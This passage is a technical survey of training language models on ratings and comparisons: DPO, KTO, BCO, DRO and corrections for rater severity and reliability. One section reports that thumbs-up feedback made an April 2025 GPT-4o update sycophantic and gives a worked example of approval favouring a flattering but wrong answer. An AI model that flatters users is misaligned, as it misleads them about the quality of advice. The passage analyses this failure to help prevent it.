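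Thurstone's model gives a rough estimate of how low the error in comparisons must be. Suppose a rater scores two answers of similar quality on a fine scale, with the same thresholds and independent errors. If the rater instead compared the answers using the same impressions, we would learn only which impression was stronger, so we would need about 157 comparisons to estimate the gap as precisely as 100 pairs of scores. A comparison is more informative than a pair of scores if seeing the answers side by side reduces the typical error in the perceived gap by more than about 20%.

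This calculation assumes a small gap. When the gap is twice the typical error, a comparison gives only about a fifth as much information, because nearly everyone picks the same answer and we learn little about how much better it is. Comparisons are most useful between items that are hard to tell apart. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two edited images that both follow the instructions and get similar high scores, although one fits the edit into the scene more realistically.

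A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries much less information than a fine-grained score. Two such ratings show which answer is better only when one is up and the other is down, and each split of this kind is worth one comparison. In the chatbot example, the severe and lenient raters each split on 42% of pairs, so 100 pairs of ratings give as much information about the order as 42 comparisons. For a rater with a threshold of 3, who rejects almost everything, 100 pairs are worth only 10 comparisons.

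If a rater rejected everything, comparisons would be the only way to learn the rater's order of preference. In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove that ratings can be more informative than comparisons, and vice versa. They study how to estimate an unknown distribution from random points. A point is "good" if the distribution's density there is above some cut-off, and the point with the higher density wins a comparison.

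We learn nothing about the centre of a bell curve from good/bad labels if the cut-off is so high that every point is bad. But if the point 0.1 beats the point 0.5, the centre must be closer to 0.1 than to 0.5, so it is below 0.3. Each comparison rules out some possible centres in this way.

The reverse happens with the exponential distribution, which can describe the time until the next bus. Its density is θe^(−θx), where x is the waiting time in hours and θ is the average number of buses per hour. Shorter waits have a higher density whatever θ is, so the shorter wait is always preferred and we can't learn anything about θ from comparisons. But the good/bad labels can change with θ. With a density cut-off of 0.5, waits below 0.69 hours are good if θ is 1, and waits below 0.60 hours are good if θ is 3. The limit is also 0.69 hours if θ is 2, but we can tell this apart from a θ of 1 because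 the average wait is half as long.

Jourdan and Flammarion also show that good/bad labels can make learning much faster. With 100 times as many points, the error usually shrinks by a factor of 10, but with these labels it can shrink by a factor of about 100. The faster rate requires labels without noise, because each label must strictly rule out some values of θ. With labels that follow the threshold model, the error still shrinks only tenfold. The faster rate is therefore unlikely to apply to people who give the same greeting a 10 and a 100.

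If the cut-off is unknown, Jourdan and Flammarion pair every good point with every bad one, since the good point must have the higher density. This is the same method as using a rater's split verdicts, and both work only if the cut-off stays the same.

The cost of each judgement matters as much as the information in it. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. They requested each comparison in both orders. A comparison cost 1.3 cents, about the same as two ratings. It is reasonable to assume the same ratio for human annotators, who have to read two answers to make one comparison, unless choosing is much quicker than scoring.

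At that price, ratings become more attractive when there are several answers to the same prompt. Bansal and colleagues had five per prompt, which make ten pairs. For the price of comparing every pair once, they could have had each answer rated four times. Each rating helps to place its answer relative to all four others, whereas a comparison directly involves only two answers. Under the same assumptions as before, seeing answers side by side would have to reduce the error by about 37%, instead of 20%, for comparisons to give more accurate results for the same money. But if a different person rates each answer, differences in how harshly people rate add to the error in the ratings, so comparisons need a smaller reduction.

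## Training a language model on unpaired labels

Developers can use cheap ratings to improve a language model by fitting a reward model to them, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, and then using reinforcement learning. They can also train the language model directly on the labels, without fitting a reward model or having the model generate new answers during training. The methods for doing this with single labels are adapted from an earlier method for comparisons.

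### The constant that cancels in a comparison

The earlier method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It relies on a mathematical fact about the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, and let β set the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The model that best balances the two gives each answer a probability of

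π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. The *implied reward* of an answer is log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so

β × implied reward = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

DPO uses the left-hand side as the utility in the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, just as a rater's threshold does. The loss for each pair is −log σ(β × gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the other's. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap.

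With a single label, the constant β log Z(x) doesn't cancel. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z(x) is (e¹ + e⁰)/2 = 1.86 and its logarithm is 0.62. Subtracting this from the rewards gives implied rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. If the prompt is easier and the rewards are 3 and 2, log Z(x) rises to 2.62 and the implied rewards stay the same. The model can't give both answers a high implied reward, because making one more likely makes the other less likely. Unpaired labels can show that both answers are good, but the model's probabilities can't represent this. Each method for unpaired labels therefore needs a substitute for the constant.

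### How KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues named Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, after the psychologists whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The training data consist of prompts, each with an answer and a label of good or bad. KTO processes them in small batches:

1. Calculate the implied reward r of each answer.
2. Estimate a reference point z_0, which the whole batch shares.
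3. Calculate each answer's value, which is λ_good × σ(β(r − z_0)) for a good answer and λ_bad × σ(β(z_0 − r)) for a bad one.
4. Subtract each value from its weight (λ_good or λ_bad) and average the results to get the loss. Then adjust the model to reduce it.

In theory, z_0 is the average implied reward of the answers that the model itself would write, which is called the KL divergence. Writing new answers for every batch would be slow, so KTO estimates z_0 by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt. The matched answers would give a poor estimate because people often selected them for being especially good or bad. In a batch of three, KTO might pair the recipe request with the answer about Python, the Python question with the answer about tenancy law, and the legal question with the recipe. If the implied rewards of these mismatched answers are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.3, z_0 is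 their average, 0.2. If the average is negative, KTO sets z_0 to zero.

Suppose β is 0.1, z_0 is 0.2, both weights are 1, and an answer has an implied reward r of 10.2. Then β(r − z_0) is 1. If the label is good, the value is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If the label is bad, the value is σ(−1) = 0.27 and the loss is 0.73.

The reference point, z_0, is meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts, such as adding the same cheerful phrase to every answer. Learning to do this would also make mismatched answers that contain the phrase more likely, which would raise z_0, so the good answers would gain little. However, KTO treats z_0 as a constant when it updates the model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that KTO therefore doesn't directly minimise its stated loss, which could in principle keep training from converging.

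The weights compensate for an imbalance between the numbers of good and bad labels. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a λ_good between 10 and 15 and a λ_bad of 1, so that the good answers together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. Giving good answers equal or greater weight is odd for a method based on prospect theory, in which the typical person feels a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as a gain. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and recommend the opposite emphasis for tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also say that people almost certainly don't judge text with prospect theory's value function for money.

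The term σ(β(r − z_0)) has the same form as the threshold model, with βr as the utility and βz_0 as the threshold. But z_0 depends only on the language model and the texts in the batch, so it is the same for severe and lenient raters, and for easy and hard prompts.

### Which labels KTO ignores

A label's influence depends on the slope of the loss. For a good label, let s = β(r − z_0). With equal weights, KTO adjusts the model in proportion to σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), whereas an ordinary log loss, −log σ(s), would adjust it in proportion to 1 − σ(s).

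| s for an answer labelled good | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Log loss | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

The log loss and KTO both stop updating the model on answers labelled good that it already favours. When the model has learned to avoid an answer labelled good, the log loss produces its largest updates, while KTO produces almost none.

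With a β of 0.1, an s of −4 means that the implied reward is 40 below the reference point. Small differences per token can produce a gap this large, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If z_0 is zero, a 400-token answer reaches −40 when each token is on average about 10% less likely than under the reference model.

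At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so s is zero for every answer and all labels have the same influence. KTO begins to ignore a label only after other labels have pushed the model the other way. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the model from labeling mistakes, since a "good" label on an answer with a very low implied reward may well be wrong. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

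The KTO loss does not depend on who gave the label. An expert's correct approval of an answer at −4 has a fourteenth of the influence of a random rater's label on an answer at 0. KTO gives less weight to surprising labels, and a reliable rater with unusual knowledge or taste gives many such labels.

KTO can't correct for severity either. In the earlier example with unlinked raters, a severe rater approved the better answer 38% of the time and a lenient one approved the worse answer 62% of the time. With equal weights, KTO would make the better answer less probable and the worse one more probable.

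### What the KTO experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO in 2024 on two families of open models, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion), which are small and old by today's standards. They had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the example answers from the fine-tuning data. When the models were fine-tuned first, KTO and DPO did about equally well. Without fine-tuning, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

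Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (varied reasoning problems) and TyDiQA (questions in several languages).

| | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
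| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |
| KTO with z_0 set to zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| KTO with a log loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 5.3 on TyDiQA, a result the paper reports only in its appendix. The experiment's GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. KTO's advantage over DPO on GSM8K is therefore probably real, but the drops of about 4 points from using one answer per prompt or removing z_0 could be due to chance. KTO's score also depended heavily on its settings, falling to 43.0 when λ_good was raised to 2 and to 45.0 when β was raised to 0.5.

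In another test, they discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones. With λ_good at about 13, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data.

They also trained a Mistral model with KTO on OpenAssistant, a set of human-rated conversations, keeping only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the data. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the results show that KTO worked well with much less data, but not that it was better than DPO. Human judges compared models trained on all the data and gave KTO a clearer lead, 72.9% to 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each method.

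### Labels from split pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues derived most of the labels in these experiments from datasets of comparisons, labelling each preferred answer good and each rejected answer bad. They call this a naive assumption made for simplicity.

Labels made by splitting preference pairs are easier to learn from than real thumbs-ups. In a split pair, "good" means better than the other answer to the same prompt, so the threshold always lies between the two answers. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose, the less dangerous one is still labeled good. Differences in raters' severity don't affect the labels, because a rater's threshold is the same for both answers and cancels out when the rater chooses between them. Easy and hard prompts also have the same approval rate, since each pair provides one good and one bad label.

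Keeping only one answer from each pair, or discarding 90% of the good answers, doesn't change what the labels mean, because someone still produced each label by comparing two answers. These tests show that KTO doesn't need both answers from a pair, but they don't show how well it handles labels from people who saw only one.

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) came closer to real use by taking the individual helpfulness scores in UltraFeedback and treating a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Approval rates now varied by prompt. For example, GPT-3.5's answers got far fewer thumbs-ups on factual questions than in open-ended conversations. KTO failed to improve the small model StableLM on two of the three datasets they built this way, but it did not fail on the larger Mistral model.

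The settings may explain part of this failure. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at five times that for KTO because its implied rewards tend to be smaller than DPO's. All the simulated users also had the same threshold, a score of 5, so even this test had no severe or lenient raters.

### Contradictory votes and cycles

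Ethayarajh and colleagues explain KTO's success partly by saying that it ignores noisy and intransitive data. Their theorem about this concerns a single pair of answers, A and B, on which people disagree. A share p of the voters, more than half, prefers A. The best model according to DPO then satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(A)/π_ref(B).

If p is 60% and β is 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. DPO therefore makes the less popular answer the more likely one only if the reference model gives it more than 58 times the probability of the other answer. The model that minimises KTO's loss always gives answer A, regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

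Small differences in token probability can produce a ratio near 58 to 1 when answers are long. If A and B are both 200 tokens long, and the typical token has a probability of 49% in A and 50% in B, then B is already 57 times as likely as A under the reference model. The theorem's condition could therefore hold for many pairs of long answers. DPO still multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 58. B remains more likely because its probability under the reference model was so much higher than A's, and the penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference model's behaviour.

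KTO keeps raising the implied reward of an answer that 60% of people approve until training stops, because the good labels always outweigh the bad ones by the same proportion. It would do the same for an answer that 95% approve. With a log loss, σ(s) would instead settle at 60% for the first answer and 95% for the second, which preserves the difference. KTO's implied reward is therefore not an estimate of latent utility, even with unlimited data from identical raters. The method also disregards the 40% who prefer another answer, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

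An intransitive preference requires at least three answers, so none of this involves one. If the votes are A over B, B over C and C over A, splitting the pairs gives each answer one good label and one bad label. With equal weights and the same reference point, these labels cancel exactly, so KTO learns nothing from the cycle. DPO's loss is lowest when all three implied rewards are equal, so it also favours none of the answers. The theorem gives no reason to expect KTO to handle cycles better than DPO.

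The evidence about noise is indirect. In the Zephyr experiment, replacing KTO's loss with a log loss lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points, as we would expect if ignoring surprising labels helps, but it raised the TyDiQA score by 5.4 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues otherwise infer the role of noise from KTO's good results on datasets they consider noisy. A more direct test would be to reverse a known share of the labels and compare how much each method's scores fall.

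Noisy votes can harm DPO. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs of Reddit comments. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, fell from 6.84 to 6.49 with DPO. It rose to 7.23 when they used the difference in votes to set a target probability for each pair, so that a comment with slightly more votes should win only slightly more than half the time. DPO sets that target at 100% for every pair, which would require an infinite gap in reward. Their method needs pairs as well as scores, but it shows that a method can cope with noisy votes by recording how strong each preference is, without ignoring the labels that surprise the model.

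### Other replacements for the constant

Jung and colleagues propose *binary classifier optimization*, or BCO, which uses the log loss to train the language model as a classifier that predicts whether an answer will get a thumbs-up. They prove that, for any pair of answers to the same prompt, this loss is larger than DPO's, so if it approaches zero, DPO's loss must too. With contradictory labels neither loss can reach zero, and the proof doesn't show that the same model minimizes both.

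The gap between the two losses depends on the zero point of the rewards. Suppose β times the implied reward is 1 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one. DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 0.63. If we add 4 to both values, DPO's loss stays the same, but the classifier's rises to 3.06 because it now predicts a thumbs-up for the bad answer. BCO corrects this by subtracting the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers, which brings the loss back to 0.63.

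If a chatbot is better at writing than at coding, most thumbs-ups will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-downs from coding prompts. With one midpoint for all prompts, the model could still learn to avoid whatever is typical of code. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up data, then weights each thumbs-down by the odds. If 20 of 100 coding labels are thumbs-ups, each thumbs-down gets a weight of 0.25, so the 80 thumbs-downs count as much as the 20 thumbs-ups. If 80% of the writing labels are thumbs-ups, each thumbs-down gets a weight of 4.

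With StableLM, both corrections helped. The trained model beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time with the plain log loss, 13.8% with the midpoint, 14.8% with the weights and 16.2% with both. BCO uses a log loss and did better than KTO on these datasets, which casts some doubt on the claim that KTO's loss is better because it ignores surprising labels.

The ideal replacement would be different for each prompt, as Z(x) is. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to estimate it. Their method, *direct reward optimization* (DRO), minimises half the average of

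(r(x, y) − V(x) − τ × implied reward)².

Here r(x, y) is the score or label that the answer received, τ corresponds to β, and V(x) is the second network's estimate of τ log Z(x). In the example with two equally likely answers, V(x) should be 0.62 for the prompt with rewards of 1 and 0, and 2.62 for the easier prompt. DRO subtracts V(x) from the reward, so it learns the same probabilities for both prompts, 73% for the better answer and 27% for the worse one.

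Learning V(x) requires overlap, just as separating a rater's severity from an item's quality does. If each prompt has only one answer and the second network can fit every prompt exactly, it can set V(x) equal to the label. The loss is then zero even though every implied reward is zero and the language model has learned nothing. DRO works only to the extent that the second network has to generalise from one prompt to similar ones, or that some prompts have several answers, as in UltraFeedback.

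In side-by-side tests with another language model as the judge, DRO beat KTO 63.4% of the time on a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% of the time on one with 3 billion. But DRO used the actual scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above the average of its batch. KTO might also have done better with a higher penalty strength, since the best of the three that Richemond and colleagues tried was the highest. They say that wider tests on larger models are needed.

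*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids estimating the constant by changing the reward. It replaces an answer's score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer that beats 90% of them gets 0.9. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the constant has an exact formula:

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

A harsh scorer who takes two points off every answer doesn't change the quantiles. But finding a quantile requires several scored answers to the same prompt. A reward model can easily score as many answers as we need, but a single thumbs-up from one user isn't enough to find a quantile.

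*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to diffusion models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. The exact probability of an answer takes too much computation to calculate in these models, so the method, ELBO-KTO, estimates a lower bound on it instead. Its reference point is the average implied reward of the batch, which is simpler than using KTO's mismatched answers.

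This average depends on which examples are in the batch. Suppose β is 1, all good answers have an implied reward of 2 and all bad ones −2. In a batch of nine good answers and one bad one, the average is 1.6, so each good answer is only 0.4 above it. In a batch of one good answer and nine bad ones, the average is −1.6, so the good answer is 3.6 above it. A good label has about nine times as much influence in the first batch as in the second. BCO's midpoint would be zero in both. Jindal and colleagues prove that, among reference points shared by a batch, the average gives the least random error in the centred rewards. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* points out that reference points based on batches introduce bias. Both can be right, since an estimate can have little random error and still be off in a consistent direction.

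An AI judge preferred the diffusion model's answers after training to its answers before training about 66% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another. This shows that unpaired labels can improve such a model, but comparisons might have improved it more.

### Comparisons since 2025

KTO and BCO are still the standard methods for this kind of data, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* used them as its two representative examples in May 2026. But later tests have not repeated KTO's large advantage over DPO. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), KTO came tenth of eleven on MT-Bench, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

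| | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.13 |
| KTO | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.78 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 9.05 |

Almost all of the gap between KTO and DPO comes from Mistral. On the other three models, the two methods differ by at most 0.1. The paper isn't a neutral source, because it promotes its own variants of DPO, which took the top two places. *Explicit Preference Optimization* likewise reports that its own method beats KTO on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

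Tests that give KTO and DPO the same data can't easily show how KTO would do on real thumbs-ups, because DPO needs pairs, which researchers then have to split for KTO. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) defines KTO's single labels and DPO's pairs on the same source dataset. A company deciding what to collect would learn more by spending the same budget on unpaired ratings for one model and comparisons for another, then seeing which model users prefer.

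### What thumbs-ups rewarded in GPT-4o

A better loss can't help if the labels favor the wrong behavior. The best-documented example from a product with many users is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, although OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in reinforcement learning rather than with a method like KTO.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that these changes and the thumbs data together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the effect came from the thumbs data.

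Labels could favour flattery even when users label honestly. Suppose 70% of users approve of a plain, correct answer, and a flattering answer contains an error that only 20% of users notice. If 30% of those who notice approve anyway, and 85% of the others approve, the flattering answer has an approval rate of 74%, so every method in this section would favour it.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness, because they also depended on what users like in the moment. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. Those users seemed to like the model, but these measures could hardly show that it had learned to please people too much. Including side-by-side comparisons did not prevent the mistake, so unpaired ratings alone do not explain it.

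Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the positive results from users over the testers' impressions. Two days after the release, something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage before withdrawing the update.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users give a thumbs-up within moments of reading an answer, often before they can know whether the advice is good. Asking them again a week later would produce another unpaired rating that could reflect what happened when they followed the advice.

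## Rater corrections and anchors in language-model training

Methods that train language models on unpaired labels treat a thumbs-down from a severe rater the same as one from a lenient rater. A developer can correct for the difference before training, by adjusting the ratings, or afterwards, by adjusting the reward model's scores. Exam boards have adjusted ratings for rater severity for decades. Most recent work on language models adjusts or diagnoses existing scores, and little of it trains a model on corrected ratings.

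### Severity and a new ranking of models

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings from OpenAI's research on summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale of 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 systems, including human writers and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

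T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest average rating of any model, followed by another model trained on examples and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. If the corrected ranking is right, a developer who relied on the raw averages would have picked the wrong model.

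However, the new ranking may not use a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems, each needing its own zero point, and describe no step that links them. Two systems could both have a true average quality of 0, but be rated by panels with average severities of 1 and −1. If each model sets its own panel's average severity to zero, the first system gets an average quality of −1 and the second gets 1. The models correct for differences within each panel, but the whole difference between the panels remains in the ranking. Setting each system's average quality to zero instead would make all the systems tie.

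The zeros would match if the same raters had judged every system equally often. But rater severity would then lower every system's raw average by a similar amount, so correcting for it shouldn't change the ranking much. The paper says most raters evaluated all 19 summaries of each article they saw, but 6,312 ratings are enough to cover all 19 summaries for at most half of the 639 articles.

Part of the reordering also appeared without any correction for raters. A partial credit model with no rater terms, again fitted separately for each system, already moved the leading human-feedback model from third place to second. Estimates of each rater's severity and six thresholds relied on an average of only about 22 summaries per system, and most raters seldom used the low marks on the scale. Small samples and separate zeros could both explain why the same rater looked severe on one system and lenient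 on another.

A joint model could settle the matter. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one with a term for each system but could not estimate it. One likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one system, so raising a system's term by 1 and lowering the quality of all its summaries by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst can avoid this problem by dropping the system term, fitting all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then averaging the estimated qualities by system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and they did not train a model on the corrected ratings.

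### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts the output of a reward model instead of the ratings. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, the predicted rating from rater j is

rating = α_j r + β_j.

A lenient rater has a high offset β_j, and a rater who keeps to a narrow part of the scale has a small slope α_j. Raj fits a line to each rater's past ratings and then uses partial pooling to pull the slopes and offsets towards the average.

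The main test used 1,394 people from PRISM, who had each scored at least six chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj predicted scores that the method had not seen:

| Prediction | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score without calibration | 27.1 |
| One line for all raters | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.3 |

The pooled lines lowered the error by 8.58%, or about two points out of 100, compared with a single line for everyone. The paper says that unpooled lines overfit and make predictions worse, but in its own results they achieved most of this improvement. Pooling matters more for people with few ratings. Pooled lines beat the single line once a rater had given five ratings, while unpooled lines needed 20. With only three ratings, even the pooled lines did worse than the single line.

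The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations instead of random answers. Someone who enjoys a conversation probably scores all its answers highly, so a random split lets the method learn about the held-out answers from others in the same conversation. The smaller figure better indicates how well the method would predict ratings of a new conversation.

Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which reduce the error by 7.46% on their own, compared with 0.74% for the slopes. The slopes need a working reward model, but the gain from the offsets remains even when the reward scores are scrambled so that they have nothing to do with the answers. If one person's scores average 80 and everyone else's average 60, then 80 is a better guess than 60 for that person's next score, whatever the answer.

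We therefore know that people's average scores differ, but not why. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts, so a high average could come from a lenient rater or from good answers. The reward model links the raters by placing all the answers on one scale, and a rater's offset is the part of their average that the model's scores don't explain. But this reward model picked the preferred answer in only 64% of pairs from people outside its training data. If one person's answers were better than another's in ways the model missed, that difference ends up in the offset and looks like leniency.

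PluriHarms doesn't have this problem, because all its annotators rated the same prompts. The error fell by 9.66% there, but using offsets alone or slopes alone made the predictions worse. The offset is the predicted rating at a reward of zero, so if most rewards lie far from zero, changing only the offset or only the slope can move the line away from the data.

The method also failed badly in some tests. The error rose by 171% with a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and by 110% with one built on Yi 1.5 34B, which has a similar architecture. These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its raters, and Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. Both failures occurred when the reward model had learned to predict coherence and gave nearly the same score to everything. This may be the cause, since a slope is hard to estimate when the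 scores barely vary, but the paper reports the pattern only as an observation. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method lowered the error with all three reward models tested, including a small Llama model.

Correcting each rater with a straight line also requires a fine rating scale. On MultiPref, where people chose among five ordered options, a formula in the paper predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%. A developer with thumbs-up ratings would have to estimate a threshold for each rater instead of a line.

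### Why the correction never changes which answer wins

Raj proves that the correction can't change how answers rank for any one rater whose slope, α_j, is positive, because if r(A) is greater than r(B), then α_j r(A) + β_j is greater than α_j r(B) + β_j. It therefore can't change which answer a developer would select for that rater, or how often the reward model agrees with people's choices, which was 68.34% before and after the correction. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the result.

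Rater differences can still matter, because the proof takes the reward model's ranking as given. That ranking may already be wrong if the reward model learned from uncorrected ratings by different people. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 2 and answer B a true quality of 1. A severe rater whose line is 10r + 40 gives A a 60, and a lenient rater whose line is 10r + 60 gives B a 70. A reward model trained on these two ratings will rank B above A, and applying any rising line to its scores will preserve that order.

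The correction has to come before training to fix this. Subtracting each rater's offset and dividing by the slope turns the 60 into (60 − 40)/10 = 2 and the 70 into (70 − 60)/10 = 1, which restores the right order. But we may not be able to estimate the offsets from a reward model trained on the raw ratings. If the model predicts exactly 60 for A and 70 for B, it fits both ratings perfectly and leaves no error from which we could detect that one rater was severe. Raj's reward model avoids this problem because it learned from comparisons, in which the offsets cancel. A developer who has only ratings needs some overlap between raters instead.

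Raj also reports two experiments that trained language models. In one, Raj relabelled pairs of answers with the corrected reward model and trained new models on those labels with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from held-out people rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model and 8.8 for a Llama model. The correction is very unlikely to explain these gains if both answers in a pair go through the same rater's line, because the corrected and uncorrected rewards then rank the answers in the same order. Perhaps the reward model's labels were less noisy than people's. Relabelling the pairs with the uncorrected reward would show whether the correction added anything.

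The other experiment used reinforcement learning. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from the reference model, while training with the corrected reward remained stable. In theory, adding the same offset to the reward for every answer to a prompt doesn't change the ideal model, because the constant Z(x) absorbs it. A slope of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The correction may therefore have helped by keeping the model close to the reference model, in which case a stronger penalty would have worked too.

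### Weighting labels by reliability

Severity corrections give a careful rater and a careless one the same say. A developer could also estimate how accurate each rater is and build that into the loss. For example, if rater j reports their real opinion with probability p_j and the opposite otherwise, then the probability of a "good" label is

P(good) = p_j σ(s) + (1 − p_j)(1 − σ(s)).

Here s is how far the model currently places the answer above the threshold. If training minimises the negative log of this probability, the influence of a "good" label depends on who gave it:

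| Rater's accuracy | Influence when s = 0 | Influence when s = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary log loss) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When s is −4, the label contradicts what the model has learned. A label from a rater who is 90% accurate still has about 14 times the influence of one from a rater who is 60% accurate, whereas KTO would give both the same weight, 0.018. This loss therefore protects the model from careless raters without ignoring every label that contradicts what it has learned.

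Estimating the accuracies requires repeated labels or overlap between raters, and many datasets have neither. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, without which nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. Personal details are a poor substitute for IDs. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, explained people's slopes and offsets in PRISM. The only clear association was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

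Some recent reward models allow for raters who are noisier than others. Raj cites one by Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), which makes a rater's rationality depend on the context. The most useful test for unpaired labels would train two language models on the same ratings, one with reliability weights and one without, and have users compare them. The annotation studies tested only the inferred labels, and on matters of taste the weights would penalize careful raters who hold minority views.

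### When a rater changes

Giving a rater a fixed slope, offset or accuracy also means assuming that the way they rate doesn't change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or distressing material may change what raters reward, perhaps making them favour emotionally validating answers. They present this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but have no data showing that it happens.

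Their argument about averaging is sound. If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, collecting more labels reduces the resulting noise. But averaging doesn't remove a lasting shift. Suppose rested raters prefer an accurate answer to a soothing one 70% of the time and exhausted raters do so 40% of the time. If half the labels come from exhausted raters, the accurate answer will be preferred 55% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will only estimate that 55% more precisely. The states of raters working under the same conditions may also change together, in which case checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal the problem.
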